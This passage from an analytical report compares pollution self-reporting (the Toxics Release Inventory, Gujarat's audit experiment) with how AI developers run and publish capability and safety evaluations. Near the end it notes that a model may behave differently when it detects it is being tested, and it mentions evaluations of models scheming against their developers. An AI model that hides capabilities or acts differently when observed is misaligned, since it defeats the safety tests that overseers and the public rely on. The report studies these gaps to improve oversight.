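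Neither result measures accuracy directly. A lower reported figure could mean less pollution or a bigger understatement, and a higher one could correct an old underestimate or add a safety margin. For the Clean Air Act pollutants, a real reduction is the more plausible explanation, because understating them was riskier. But states that fined companies for missing forms may also have enforced the Act more strictly, which could have reduced pollution even without the fines. Bui also left states with numerical reduction targets out of her comparison of programmes, because those states' policies overlapped too much to separate.

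Brehm and Hamilton found that not knowing the rules was a common reason companies didn't file. Larger fines would do little about that, and practical help may work better. Bui found that technical advice and education did the most to reduce toxic releases, although the results varied between groups of states and chemicals. She also suggests that some facilities may have needed to improve their accounting before they could cut pollution.

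### Auditors whom the plant doesn't choose

Audits can raise the chance of detecting misreporting, but in most audits the company chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor known for strictness may lose business.

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has had this problem since 1996, when its High Court set up an audit system for plants with high pollution potential. Auditors visit each plant three times a year, measure the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and send a report to the state regulator. Before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable, even though an audit firm can't work for the same plant more than three years in a row and auditors who file false reports can lose their certification. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but plants paid an average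 of about 24,000 ($480) for an audit, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator at 473 plants. They picked about half of the plants at random for a new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
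- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges re-checked a sample of these plants too. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for suspended particulate matter (fine dust and droplets in chimney gas), but the colleges found that 59% did.

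The auditors also reported a suspicious number of readings just under the limit:

| | Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | Re-checks in the same range |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Auditors seem to have invented results that were good enough to pass but not good enough to attract attention. If plants had been controlling their pollution just well enough to pass, the re-check results would also have clustered just within the limit, and they did not.

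Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new system, which they had not chosen. The improvement therefore didn't come from hiring more honest auditors.

#### Did the plants get cleaner?

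About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, or about a fifth of the typical variation in readings. Water pollution accounted for most of the difference, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The result depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the difference to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine, because the same plants had long records of breaking the rules.

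The reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits how the regulator used its penalties. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in over 70% of cases. For plants up to one and a half times over the limit, it did so in less than 10%. Accurate audits made these penalties a bigger threat only to the plants the regulator was likely to punish.

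The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most, though it offers some clues. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses for accuracy began. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system after one of their clients in that group had a surprise re-check. Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little, because an auditor could have taken the money and kept inventing readings.

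The new system cost about $1,300 per plant, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the benefits from lower pollution at $7,300. They warn that the estimate depends on strong assumptions, and that results might weaken over a longer period if the people doing the re-checks began colluding with the auditors.

Besides objecting to the cost of Gujarat's audits, companies asked the High Court to scrap the requirement because the regulator wasn't following up on the reports. They lost, but their complaint was reasonable. The regulator barely reviewed the reports because it thought they were inaccurate, and auditors had little reason to make them accurate if nobody was going to use them.

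A similar system for the TRI would be harder to run. The Gujarat auditors measured concentrations at particular outlets, but a TRI figure covers a full year of releases from every leak, tank and chimney on the site. A TRI auditor would have to check purchase records and operating hours as well as take samples, and would probably charge more.

### Measuring at the boundary

Another weakness of the Gujarat audits was that plants knew the dates in advance, so they could run their pollution controls properly on those days and neglect them afterwards. A monitor that runs all year is much harder to prepare for. All 29 environmental experts ProPublica interviewed on the subject said that requiring more facilities to monitor their toxic air releases was among the most important ways EPA could improve its data. Throwe said that measurement had become far more feasible since Congress passed the Clean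 Air Act in 1970, but was still rare.

The federal refinery rule is the best-known American example. It followed a lawsuit that the Environmental Integrity Project, Air Alliance Houston and other groups filed against EPA in 2012. From 2018 it required refineries to measure benzene at their fence lines and report the readings. If a refinery's annual average, minus benzene from other sources, exceeded an "action level" of 9 micrograms per cubic metre, the refinery had to find the cause and deal with it.

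Because of this duty, the company found the tank that leaked at the Navajo refinery in New Mexico in the spring of 2019 and took it out of service. Using a better emission factor would not have helped the company find the leak.

The rule is slower to catch short episodes, because it uses an annual average. Suppose the reading at a fence is normally 3 micrograms per cubic metre but jumps to 100 for two weeks. The average for the year is:

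(50 × 3 + 2 × 100) ÷ 52 = 6.7

That is below the action level, so the refinery would not have to investigate. When a leak does push the average over 9, the neighbours have already breathed the benzene. While the Navajo tank was leaking, benzene levels in several parts of the town probably exceeded ten times California's one-hour safety threshold during dozens of hours, according to Oil & Gas Watch. The campaigners behind the site want refineries to start hourly monitoring as soon as a reading is too high.

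The action level also doesn't depend on what a refinery reports. A refinery could understate its emissions tenfold and still stay below 9 micrograms if it is fairly clean or its equipment is far from the fence. The comparison of three refineries described earlier found large gaps only because outside modellers used the readings to test the reported figures. Oil & Gas Watch urged EPA to do this itself and correct its national emissions inventory.

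Refineries also supply the fence-line readings, so the system still relies on refineries to run the monitors properly. But faking a year of readings at every point around a refinery would be much riskier than choosing a favourable emission factor, which may be legal.

An internal EPA presentation from 2016 warned that as more people bought their own pollution monitors, they might start to ask whether the TRI figures matched "real" levels.

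### Prescribing the method

Regulators can also limit a company's choice of calculation. The federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program does this more than the TRI, which accepts any reasonable estimate. The program is separate from the voluntary climate reports that companies often revise upward. Congress ordered it in 2008, and it has collected data since 2010. About 8,200 large emitters have to report (Chemnick, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*, 2026), and the data cover 85–90% of American emissions (EDGI, *Trends and Accountability in EPA Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Data*, 2026).

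If two similar plants must use the same formula, neither can lower its figure by switching formulas. This should prevent many changes that exist only on paper and make comparisons fairer, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy, because the required formula may give figures that are too low. Similarly, the 2001 lead rule made companies report more precisely but may not have improved their estimates as much as the digit tests suggested.

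A prescribed method also gives companies a reason to lobby over the formula. Santarsiero (2026) reports in *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* that the oil and gas industry has tried to weaken the rules for reporting methane but keep the federal system, which it relies on.

#### Does the programme still operate?

The programme still exists, but its future is uncertain. In September 2025 EPA proposed to end the reporting requirement permanently for 46 of the 47 categories of emitters and suppliers. The remaining category, petroleum, would get separate treatment, according to NAM's *EPA Pushes Back GHG Reporting Deadline as It Contemplates the Program's Future*. (NAM is the National Association of Manufacturers.)

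Companies would normally have reported their 2025 emissions by March 31, 2026. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved the deadline to October 30, by which time the agency expected to have finished the repeal. The repeal was still unfinished on October 8, when the agency postponed the deadline again, to March 10, 2027, saying it was still reassessing the programme (EPA, 2026). In July 2026 the newest public figures were for 2023.

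EPA argues for repealing its greenhouse gas reporting programme partly because of the burden on industry. It also says the programme "has no material impact on improving human health and the environment", according to ESG Post's *US EPA extends greenhouse gas reporting deadline to October 2026*. Counting emissions doesn't itself reduce them, but that could also be said of the TRI, and its figures helped managers and regulators decide what to cut.

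The companies that report don't all want the same thing. NAM had asked EPA for the first delay. The Carbon Capture Coalition objected that a federal tax credit for capturing carbon dioxide depends on the reports and that repeal would endanger billions of dollars of investment, according to NTD's *EPA Moves to Repeal Greenhouse Gas Emissions Reporting Rules*.

Repeal might not save companies as much work as they hope, either. The American law firm Beveridge & Diamond advises in *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* that companies may need to stay ready to file federal reports while also tracking new state requirements. A company with plants in several states could have to follow several sets of rules instead of one.

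## How much freedom do AI developers have over the results they publish?

The greenhouse gas programme prescribes a formula, and even the TRI fixes the quantity a facility must count, pounds of a listed chemical per year. AI developers usually choose both the quantity and the method. They decide which abilities to test, and they write or pick the tasks, run the tests themselves and publish the results in a system card. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues) notes that social media companies could also largely choose what to measure, and how, in their reports on content moderation, and that they rarely gave outsiders enough access to validate the figures.

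Whether a developer wants a high score depends on the test. A high score on a mathematics or programming benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing models) helps sell a model. A high score on a test of whether the model can help someone make a pathogen may oblige the developer to add safeguards or delay the release. Scores depend heavily on elicitation, the effort put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and extra training. Weak elicitation lowers the score on both kinds of test, so it hurts a developer commercially on the benchmarks but can benefit the developer on the pathogen test.

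Hacking falls somewhere in between, because the skills that make a model dangerous also help companies find flaws in their own software. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted its cybersecurity model to vetted users in November. A company with such a product has some reason to show how capable the product is.

### Which version, and with what tools?

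Suppose a developer tests a new model on 100 hacking exercises. In each one the model has to break into a deliberately insecure computer and find a hidden piece of text.

The developer first has to decide which version of the model to test. Public versions usually refuse dangerous requests. Suppose a test has 100 exercises, and the public version refuses 60 and solves 4 of the other 40, for a score of 4%. A "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, attempts all 100 and solves 10. The 4% score reflects what an ordinary user would get. Someone who found a way around the refusals would get something closer to 10%, so that score is the better guide to the danger if the safeguards fail.

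System cards don't always make clear which kind of figure they give. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a company-by-company review by an AI-risk non-profit, lists one developer that reported using helpful-only versions in its tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Another developer's card mentioned such versions, along with special prompts and supporting software, but didn't specify which tests used them.

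Outside testers also have to choose whether to score a model alone or the whole system that customers use. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reproduces a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which two commercial models, Fable 5 and Sol, are scored "as deployed systems with fallbacks". A fallback sends some requests to a different model. Scores that include fallbacks fairly measure what customers buy, but not what the main model can do alone.

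If the developer also provides a code editor and a terminal for running commands, the helpful-only model might solve 20 exercises instead of 10. It might solve more if the developer rewrites the prompts after studying earlier failures, which the same review lists as another technique in use.

Small losses of this kind add up quickly. *Frontier Lag*, a study of how academic papers test AI models, considers nine ways in which a test can fall short of the best available setup. If each one preserves 95% of the model's ability and they act independently, the test captures:

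0.95⁹ = 63%

A test that captures 90% of a model's ability at each of nine steps captures only 39% overall. *Frontier Lag* (2026) also estimates the actual losses, which together leave about 12%, but that figure is less reliable because the steps can compensate for one another and four of the estimates also involve a change of model. For example, it estimates a loss of nearly half from the software that helps a model work through a task, but the comparison also replaces Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Developers should do better than academics at testing their own models, since they have the newest versions and plenty of computing power. But their losses also multiply, so a developer that was slightly careless at every step could miss a third of a dangerous ability without making any obvious mistake.

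### How many attempts?

The model in the example solves 20% of the exercises on one try. If it has a 20% chance on every exercise, and each attempt is independent, its chance of solving an exercise at least once in 12 attempts is:

1 − 0.8¹² = 93%

If instead the model always solves the same 20 exercises and never solves the others, its score after 12 attempts is still 20%. The true result is probably somewhere between the two figures, and only a test with repeated attempts can show where. The Future of Life Institute found that one developer reported results for 12 attempts on similar exercises. That seems the right way to assess the risk from an attacker who can keep trying, but less so for one whose first failure would set off an alarm.

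Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, show how much the counting rule matters even when the model, the questions and the tools stay the same. These Google researchers wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into families of four close variants and tested 18 models. The five best did as follows:

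| Counting rule | Score of the five best models |
|---|---|
| At least one success within a family of variants | 100% |
| Correct on a single try | 96–98% |
| Consistently correct across repeated tries and variants | 80.5–92.4% (average 85.8%) |

All three rows are accurate, and a developer could choose any of them as the headline result. Chance alone would explain most of the drop between the second and third rows. A model that answers correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right 0.97⁴ = 88.5% of the time. Less capable models' scores fell much more under the stricter rule, and the worst model was consistently correct on only 18.6% of families.

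The right row depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who plans to let a model handle invoices unsupervised needs the third row. For a dangerous ability, the first row may be more informative, because a criminal might need only one working answer. A developer that reported only consistent success at making a weapon, and not occasional success, would make its model look safer by using a strict standard.

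### Which tasks?

The 20% in the hacking example is an average across all 100 exercises. Suppose 50 of them are for beginners, and the model solves 18 of those, while the other 50 are for professionals, and it solves 2. A developer that publishes only the results on the professional exercises reports 4%, the same figure as for the version that refused most of the work. The developer might have a good reason to leave out the beginners' exercises, since solving them may be weak evidence about real attacks. But leaving them out lowers the score from 20% to 4%, and a reader who sees only the 4% won't know that the developer did so.

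Kelly and colleagues also selected their tasks. They kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they favoured questions on which a failure would look absurd. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it excludes questions that all five models got right every time, so the best models' failure rate of about 14% under the strictest rule doesn't apply to easy questions in general.

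Google gained little from this freedom. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that a rival's model got the top score of 92.4%. A developer that only wanted to look good could have changed the test or withheld the results. However, the test measured everyday reliability, and a modest defeat on it hurts a developer much less than a finding that its model is too dangerous to release.

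Even a fixed set of tasks can contain mistakes. *HLE-Verified* (2026) re-examines Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used benchmark of very hard questions, because earlier research had found that errors in other benchmarks' answer keys were large enough to change model rankings. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 95%, less than a model that has memorised the official answers.

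### Who marks the answers?

A hacking exercise is easy to grade because the model either finds the hidden text or doesn't. Grading a model's advice on a laboratory procedure takes judgment, and developers increasingly use another AI model for it because experts are slow and expensive.

*LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI models behave around people when controlling household robots, offers a fairly good case for AI judges. When its judge re-scored 273 recorded episodes, it reproduced every original result. The judge also agreed with the majority of three human markers on about 90% of a sample of individual items, roughly as often as the humans agreed with each other.

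A 10% error rate matters more for rare abilities than for common ones. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 10% of good answers and wrongly passes 10% of bad ones. If 50% of a model's answers are really good, the errors cancel out and the score is still 50%. If only 2% are good, the score is:

0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 11.6%

The judge makes the model look almost six times as capable as it is. A judge that erred only in the other direction would make the model look slightly safer than it is. The developer chooses the judge and writes its instructions, and so can influence which mistakes are more common, perhaps without noticing.

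### Compared with whom, and where is the line?

A score of 20% on the hacking exercises doesn't by itself show whether the model is dangerous. If professionals solve 60% in the same time and computing students solve 5%, the developer can truthfully write either that the model is far below expert level or that it is four times as good as a student. The comparison with students may be more relevant, because professionals already know how to break into computers, while a model that raises students to a higher level could create many more capable attackers.

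Finally, developers mostly decide for themselves which score is too high. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, explains that companies' policies set capability thresholds, such as the potential to help develop biological weapons, and commit the company to stronger security and safeguards as a model approaches them. But such a threshold doesn't specify a test score. Two developers whose models both score 20% on the same test could reach opposite conclusions without breaking their own policies.

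*MERCI Cards* (2026), which proposes a way to document AI systems for high-stakes work, recommends setting the pass mark before the results arrive so that nobody can choose one to fit them. In its own trial, a system that writes reports on statistical results scored 0.92 on average, but it would have failed on two skills, including its handling of limitations, if the minimum for every skill had been 0.80. The researchers admit that they had set no minimums in advance, so they could have described the same results as a comfortable pass or a clear fail.

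*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually leave out this last step and don't explain why their results, which often seem strong, show that a model is safe. That complaint is fair, and anyone can check it by reading the system cards. The essay also argues that the companies elicit dangerous abilities poorly and so underestimate them. This is harder to establish because, as the essay says, the companies don't share enough for outsiders to tell how large the problem is.

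### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

The clearest outside re-test of a developer's headline figure used a commercial benchmark, FrontierMath, which is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, could solve more than 25% of the problems, when no other model could solve more than about 2%. Epoch tested the released version of o3 the following April, and it solved about 10%.

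BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* explains that OpenAI's 25% score for o3 probably came from a version that used more computing power than the one it eventually sold. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, had mentioned "aggressive test-time compute settings" in the announcement, meaning that the model did much more computing on each problem. OpenAI had also published a lower figure in December, which matched Epoch's result. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, reports that OpenAI said it had tuned the released model for speed.

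The re-test confirmed OpenAI's lower figure, and the higher one may well have been accurate for the version that produced it. The choice of headline figure misled people, because most of them reasonably assumed that the 25% described the product they would be able to use. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, treats the gap as a reason to scrutinise benchmark results more closely.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned and paid for the benchmark's 300 core problems, and that Epoch had not communicated this clearly enough. The funding makes Epoch's re-test more convincing, because Epoch had little to gain from embarrassing OpenAI.

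A version of o3 given much more computing power apparently solved two and a half times as many problems as the released version. The same gap on a test for a dangerous ability, such as a biology test, would be much more worrying if the developer published only the lower score. That score would be a poor guide to what a well-funded group could get out of the model.

### Choosing which score to publish

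Developers can also test several versions of a model and publish only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers were doing this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a public ranking that the press and the industry follow closely.

Singh and colleagues found that the Arena let some companies test many private versions without having to publish their scores. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. They found no private versions from academic laboratories. The version on the public leaderboard was also not guaranteed to be the one customers could use.

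Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose 27 identical models each have a true score of 1,200, and chance variation in the votes typically moves a score by about 10 points either way. The highest of the 27 scores will on average be about 20 points too high. Real versions also differ in quality, so the developer may find one that is better, or at least better at pleasing Arena voters.

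Singh and colleagues tried this themselves with small models from Cohere, the company where many of them worked:

| Pair submitted | Lower score | Higher score | Other models ranked in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies | 1,052 | 1,069 | 4 |
| Two different versions of one model | 1,059 | 1,097 | 9 |

The gap between the identical copies is well within their margins of error of about 20 points each, and chance often produces gaps of that size. This supports the argument, because a company that published only the score of 1,069 would have moved up several places by luck. The gap between the two different versions was larger, but their margins still overlap slightly.

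Cohere competes with the companies it criticised, and its researchers disclosed that they had submitted models to the Arena. Their count of private versions came from samples of the site's public comparisons, so it probably missed some. The experiment with two copies was also small. Still, the statistical point doesn't depend on Cohere's motives, and anyone who can submit models privately could repeat the experiment.

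They also found that developers can climb the ranking by training on Arena conversations. In a controlled experiment, increasing the share of these conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought limited benefits on other tasks. A higher ranking obtained this way is close to a paper change, because most of the improvement exists only on the test.

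A developer could use the same method in reverse for a dangerous ability, by running a test under several reasonable setups and publishing the lowest score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* offers no evidence that anyone does this, but readers couldn't rule it out if a system card gave one score but not the number of scores the developer obtained.

### How much can outsiders check?

Epoch could re-test o3 because OpenAI had released the model and Epoch could run the benchmark itself. Outside firms that publish rankings can also test released models, and they give every developer's model the same tests. PYMNTS reported that Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026. Neither Anthropic nor Google had picked the mix of tests used in that index.

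Dangerous abilities are harder for outsiders to test. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators often get limited access, information and time. With the most basic access, they can only send the model requests and read its answers, while the deepest level lets them examine its internal workings and see comprehensive documentation. More access can reduce false negatives, in which a test misses an ability the model has, but it also creates security risks for the developer.

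An outside test that matches a developer's result doesn't necessarily confirm it. If a developer reports that its model solved 4% of a set of hacking exercises, and an outside team with two days and the public version also gets 4%, the results may match only because both used weak elicitation. An outside result higher than the developer's is much more informative, because a model can't easily solve an exercise by accident.

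### What do developers disclose about their methods?

The most systematic survey is Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public. For tests and risks, the results were:

| What the company disclosed | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of ability tests, at release | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
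| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 1 |
| Outside parties hired to assess risks | 5 |
| Thresholds for deciding when a risk is too high | 7 |
| Tests of how well safeguards worked | 3 |

Twelve companies published ability scores, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published risk tests at release. This difference fits the companies' incentives. Wan and colleagues suggest that ability scores help companies sell their models, while reporting risks could expose them to lawsuits.

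If some of the test questions were in the training data, a model may recall an answer instead of working it out, and its score will overstate what it can do on new problems. No company publishes how much its training data overlaps with the test questions, so readers can't correct for this.

Some of the low numbers have legitimate explanations. The index counts a test as repeatable only if the company releases both the code and the prompts, and releasing every prompt from a test on biological weapons could help people who want to make them. Published test questions may also end up in the next model's training data. Developers could still state how many attempts the model had and which version they tested without creating either problem.

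The survey is also getting old. It covers the companies' main models as of May 2025, such as o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and several generations have appeared since.

The index's trend needs the same care as the TRI's. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out that the criteria also changed. Only 9 of the 100 questions stayed the same, 55 were new, and many of the rest became stricter. The number of companies that prepared their own reports for the index also fell from 14 to 7, and companies that did so tended to score higher. Some of the decline was real, since AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing the computing power and energy it used for training, but it is impossible to tell how much from the two averages.

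#### Reports on dangerous abilities

The best system cards give a lot of detail. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes one with about 14 pages on hacking. The card names the tools the model had, including a terminal, a code editor and standard software for breaking into systems. The tests included 23 private exercises that the developer built with the security company Irregular, and simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines from a collaboration with Carnegie Mellon University. An expert could reasonably judge from this whether the tests were hard enough, although outsiders could not repeat the private exercises.

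Practice varies between developers and between tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compares the reports for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a checklist of the details outside experts need to judge a test on chemical or biological weapons. People from government, universities, non-profits and AI companies helped draw up the checklist, so a developer can't easily dismiss it as a list of outsiders' demands. The paper argues that fuller reports would let many more experts spot weaknesses in the tests and suggest improvements.

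Developers' practices had improved somewhat by July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praises Anthropic for strong elicitation in its tests of whether models can do AI research by themselves or scheme against their developers. It also says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. But it says these frameworks "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the final decision. Without a numerical threshold, a developer can decide what a score means after seeing it.

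Fuller reports can also create a false sense of security. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that collects published test results in a standard format and measures how complete their documentation is, warns that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of a good test. A system card could get full marks for completeness by stating that the developer tested a version of the model that refused half the questions, and gave it one attempt and no tools. The test would still be poor, though readers could see why.

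## Which lessons carry over to AI test results, and which do not?

A good system card shows readers how a developer ran a test, but they usually can't compare the result with another developer's. Readers of the TRI can compare two factories, even if both figures are poor estimates, because every factory fills in the same form. Writers on AI disclosure mostly take their precedents from food labels, company accounts and the tobacco industry, so the comparison with the TRI is this report's own.

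### Five features of the inventory

| Feature | TRI | AI test reports |
|---|---|---|
| Common unit | Pounds, with few exceptions | None |
| Fixed form | One standard form per chemical | Some required headings, no required tests |
| Regular interval | Every year | Mostly at each release |
| Comparability between firms | Good, apart from differences in method | Poor |
| Named official who certifies | Yes | None for test results in the main laws |

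Most AI scores are percentages, but they don't share a unit because each is a percentage of a different test. Even when developers use the same test, they can report the results differently. In spring 2025 three developers reported on versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* found that Google gave margins of error but no human scores for comparison, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no margins of error.

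OpenAI used an easier version, with one correct choice per question, and reported 59% for both its new model, o3, and the older o1. SecureBio, which makes the test, later asked both models to pick out every correct choice. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that the new model was no better at this work than the old one. (OpenAI can't be blamed for ignoring SecureBio's recommended method, which came out after its report.)

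A developer may switch to a harder test because its models already score near the maximum on the easier one. Replacing tests this way makes it difficult to build a long series like the TRI's. Pounds of toluene reported in 1988 can be compared with pounds reported in 2023, but a score from an abandoned test can't be compared with a score from its successor unless somebody runs the old models on the new test.

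The law has begun to specify what a report must contain. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a California transparency report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers' summaries of their risk assessments must include the results, according to METR's (2026) guide to the main AI safety laws. But the developers still choose the tests, as if each factory reported to the TRI whichever chemicals it considered important.

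Without a fixed form, a company can also stop disclosing something it used to disclose. NTIA, an American government agency, gives an example in *AI System Disclosures* (2024). Meta's card for its first LLaMA model broke the training data down by source, but the card for LLaMA 2 mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. NTIA points out that such differences make it hard to tell whether a company is hiding information or doesn't have it.

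Most AI reports are supposed to come out when a model is released. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety results, and OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, according to Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*. Even when published on time, reports tied to releases can miss internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that a developer may use models inside the company, for example to do AI research, without linking that work to any particular release. A periodic report would cover this work.

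California has partly dealt with the problem by requiring large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Regular public reporting is rarer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found only three companies that had committed to disclosing their risk assessments publicly on an ongoing basis.

A senior manager must certify each TRI form by signing it, but METR's guide mentions no such requirement for AI test results. From 2028, an Illinois law will require a signature on a yearly audit, but from the lead auditor rather than a company official. California's penalty for false statements can reach $1 million per violation, compared with $71,545 under the TRI's law, which can count each day as a new violation. California's penalty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million,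 so the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

Giving AI reports all five features would make more errors visible, but it wouldn't make the reports accurate, just as it didn't make the TRI accurate. Most of EPA's queries start with two figures that should agree but don't, and AI reports seldom provide two such figures. In the results that *Evaluation Cards* collected, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores reported by only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

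### Where the comparison breaks down

AI test results should be much easier to verify than TRI figures. A developer can keep an exact copy of the model it tested, so an outsider could repeat the test years later, but nobody can go back and measure what came out of a chimney in 2023. Results for released models often are easier to verify, as Epoch AI showed with o3.

The advantage disappears when outsiders can't get the right version. The most worrying results often come from unreleased models or versions without safeguards, which only the developer has. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research even on public models. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection for independent testers. The European Union's Code of Practice,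 which developers can follow to comply with its AI Act, says outside evaluators should have adequate access, which may include versions with few safeguards. It recommends giving them at least 20 working days before release.

AI test results are also harder to verify than TRI figures because they matter mainly as forecasts. A TRI figure describes something that has already happened, so there is a true number of pounds even if nobody knows it. If an auditor repeats a virology test and gets the developer's score of 44%, that confirms the score, but the auditor still doesn't know whether the model would help a novice make a pathogen.

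*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay that draws on chemical and radiation regulation but not on the TRI, notes that regulators often have to estimate the harm from a small dose using studies of large ones. Some assume that any dose does proportional harm, while others assume a safe threshold, and the choice can change the estimated risk by orders of magnitude. The essay recommends separating the estimate of a risk from the decision whether to accept it, as the National Research Council urged the American government to do in 1983. An AI developer that followed this advice would justify its test methods separately from its judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable, so readers could dispute either one.

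AI test results can forecast harm before it happens, whereas TRI figures arrive long after the pollution. A developer that tests a model before release can still add safeguards or delay the release. This matters most for models whose files anyone can download, since the developer can't recall them once they are out.

Thorough checking of AI test results is affordable because there are few developers. To check the TRI this thoroughly, EPA would have to redo about 80,000 calculations a year from about 21,000 facilities. If ten AI developers each released four models a year, and three evaluators spent 20 working days on each model, the work would take 2,400 working days a year, or about 11 full-time staff. They would need computing power and unusual expertise, but a government could easily pay for a team of that size.

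Having few AI developers and reports also has disadvantages. Errors at thousands of factories can partly cancel out in a national total, but nothing offsets a badly wrong report on the most capable model. Digit tests, such as those based on Benford's law, are useless on a few dozen reports. An evaluator with five possible clients could lose a fifth of its market by offending one of them, so the pressure that made Gujarat's auditors invent readings could be stronger in AI.

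Finally, unlike a factory chimney, a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, so even an honest, independent re-run might give a falsely reassuring result.

### What would the pollution remedies look like?

#### A code for each result

The TRI's method codes are crude, but readers can learn from them whether anybody took a measurement. Similar codes for AI test results would need to cover at least who ran the test, which version of the model they tested, how many attempts it had, and what tools it could use. A label such as "10%: developer, no safeguards, 1 attempt, no tools" fits on one line, and a reader would know not to compare that result directly with one labeled "4%: outside firm, public version, 12 attempts, terminal".

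*Evaluation Cards* has built something close to this. Its records show whether a result came from the developer, a third party or both working together, and they have fields for settings such as the prompt template and the maximum length of an answer. The project has applied the format to about 102,000 published results, but most of the fields are empty. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. When developers and third parties had both reported, the developers had filled in 0.0% of these fields and the third parties 16.6%. EPA gets a code from every factory because the form requires one, and AI developers would probably need a similar requirement.

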